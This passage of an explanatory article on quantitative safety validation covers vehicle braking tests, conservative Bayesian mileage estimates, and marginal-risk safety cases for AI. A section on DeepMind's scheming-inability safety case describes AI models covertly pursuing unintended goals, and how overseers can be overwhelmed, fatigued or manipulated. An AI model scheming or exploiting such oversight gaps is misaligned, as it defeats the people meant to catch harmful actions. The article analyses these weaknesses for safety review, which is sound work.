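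Carmakers can use the same arithmetic to plan tests for induced harm. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle functions that can be dangerous even when no part has failed. In the example, automatic brakes must not activate falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one such collision every million kilometres, three million kilometres without false braking would show, with 95% confidence, that the brakes met the limit.

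That limit is strict because most false braking causes no crash, but lenient because automatic brakes don't prevent every rear-end collision. If the brakes prevented half of those collisions and their false braking caused as many collisions as the limit allows, the risk ratio would be 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. Betschinske and colleagues suggest an extra factor to correct for the collisions that the brakes can't prevent.

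### Using what the team already knew

The 3/n rule leaves out what a team knew before the first mile, such as the results of simulations or checks on a backup braking system. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The team starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test record. But few teams can justify a whole curve of probabilities, and when the record contains hardly any failures, the curve they choose can largely determine the answer.

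Zhao and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this. A team using it states only what it can defend, for example that it is 90% confident the rate is at or below some goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

In their example, human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer. After n miles without a death, it wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The worst-case prior puts the company's 90% exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to expose. The odds that the car is safe enough are then

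odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

where θ is the starting confidence, p the human rate and ε the goal. At 90% confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. The 3/n rule would require 275 million.

| Starting confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
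| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others are calculated from the formula. A company that starts with 50% confidence needs almost as many miles as the 3/n rule requires, and one that starts with 95% doesn't need to drive any. The method is conservative about whatever the company leaves unspecified, but it can't correct a starting confidence that is too high. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, because the learned software is much harder to verify.

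Under this method, no number of miles without a death can support a claim of a death rate lower than the original goal. A single death also greatly increases the miles needed to support a claim. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, a company that started at 90% would need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

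Updating the software weakens the evidence too. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the company no longer starts with 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal.

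All these figures assume that the rate stays constant for each version and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected rate, so using one in place of the other can make the answer too optimistic.

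### The estimate inside a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case pattern for *marginal risk*, the difference in risk between a new system and one that people already accept. The team making the case names the existing system and justifies that choice, checks that both systems do the same task under the same conditions, and sets a margin for how much riskier the new one may be. It then has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the difference in risk stays within the margin.

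In the running example, the team would compare operators with the function to the same operators without it. The margin needs care because the pattern supports a claim of "no less safe", which is weaker than a claim of added safety. With a margin of 10%, the function could pass even with the 210 harms of the pessimistic combination. To claim that the function adds safety, the team must show that the whole plausible range of the risk ratio lies below 1.

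Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to government tenders, where two people normally score each bid independently. In a pilot, a language model replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the AI gave inconsistent reviews in 2.8% of comparisons, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Both rates were below the 5% limit, and Lee and colleagues conclude that an organisation can safely adopt the AI.

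The conclusion is much stronger than this evidence supports. There are no agreed correct scores for tenders, so the study measured consistency. But a second reviewer is there to catch the first one's mistakes, and two reviewers who make the same mistakes agree perfectly. The slightly lower inconsistency could mean that the AI is a good reviewer or that its errors resemble the human's. The team could find out more by planting known faults in the tenders and counting how many each pair missed. The gap is also only 0.2 percentage points, or less than half a tender in 200.

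The 5% limit is also ambiguous. The pattern applies it to the difference between the two systems, which would let the AI pair reach 8% inconsistency. The case study instead compares the AI pair's inconsistency, 2.8%, directly with the limit. Because the AI replaced a person, the result doesn't show what the AI would add to two human reviewers or to one working alone.

### Relying on human oversight

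A safety case can also depend on a human safeguard that nobody has measured. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise is that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it.

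Six outside reviewers challenged this premise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that the case doesn't specify what the oversight consists of. They also consider employees a poor comparison because AI systems work faster, can produce more than people can realistically review, and can fail in the same way across many copies. The overseers are also prone to automation bias and alert fatigue, may run short of time, and may be manipulated by the model's output.

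The running example shows how much review capacity can matter. Suppose reviewers can check 100,000 actions, but the agents now take 300,000, of which 3,000 are hazardous. The reviewers still miss 200 of the 1,000 hazardous actions they check, and the other 2,000 go through unchecked. Harm rises from 200 to 2,200, although the reviewers are as careful as before and the agents are no more dangerous per action.

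Barrett and colleagues also cite two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause severe harm without any stealth, though they don't show that overseers would miss deliberate sabotage.

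The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The gaps matter less if the safety case was only a research exercise. To use it for a real deployment decision, DeepMind would need to specify who reviews what, how much they review, and how often they catch a planted problem.

### Questions for a reviewer

The questions below apply to any claim of added safety. The last column shows how large each error can be. Its figures come from the running example, except in entries that name Tesla.

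| Question | Error it exposes | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| What would the operators have caught without the function? | Counting every correct alert as a prevented harm | 700 correct alerts, of which 100 are useful |
| Were the operators in the baseline already used to the function? | Comparing with people it has made worse | 100 harms prevented instead of 40 |
| Who defined the harm, and was it before they saw the data? | Leaving out inconvenient events | Tesla's upper bound of 7.9 per million instead of 12.5 |
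| Does the exposure include harmless cases? | Missing the harm from false alarms | Risk ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.80 |
| Did anyone check cases that nobody flagged? | Missing the hazards that both overlook | Function seems to catch all the operator's misses instead of half |
| How long had people used the function? | Measuring before over-reliance develops | 130 harms instead of 160 |
| Do the safeguards fail on the same cases? | Counting the same protection twice | 60 joint misses instead of 100 |
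| Will the same supervision continue? | Treating the pair's record as the machine's own | 160 harms instead of about 300 |
| Does the conclusion hold across the plausible inputs? | Relying on a single central estimate | Risk ratio anywhere from 0.65 to 1.05 |

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before reading the developer's own assessment. The same order makes sense here, because a reviewer who has seen a precise risk ratio may find it harder to notice which input is missing.

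### When to reopen the estimate

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to monitor their systems after release, including checking whether the earlier risk estimate was accurate. Counting harms is a slow way to check this. In the running example, with 10,000 cases a month, the joint system causes about 16 harms and the operator alone about 20, but chance typically moves the monthly count by about four. If the function stopped helping, the team might need most of a year to notice.

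Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning. With 30 new misses and 10 harms from false alarms, the function does more harm than good if operators heed fewer than 40 of the 100 useful alerts. A team can track how often operators dismiss correct alerts, plant occasional hazards to measure new misses, and decide in advance which values will trigger a new estimate. During an outage, the team can also see whether operators have become worse at working without the function.

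The estimate should be reopened before any harm occurs if, for example, the mix of cases changes, reviewers' workload increases, or a new rule governs which cases they see. It should also be reopened if a kind of harm occurs that the original study didn't cover, even if the total is still within the expected range.

A new software version should also prompt a new check of the safety claim. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the organisation using it. Their pattern for updates allows a team to compare each version with the previous one, but a series of small declines in safety could pass every such check. If each version caused 5% more harm than the last, the joint system's 160 harms would rise to 204 after five updates, more than the 200 the operator caused alone. The team should therefore also compare every version with the original operator-only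 baseline.
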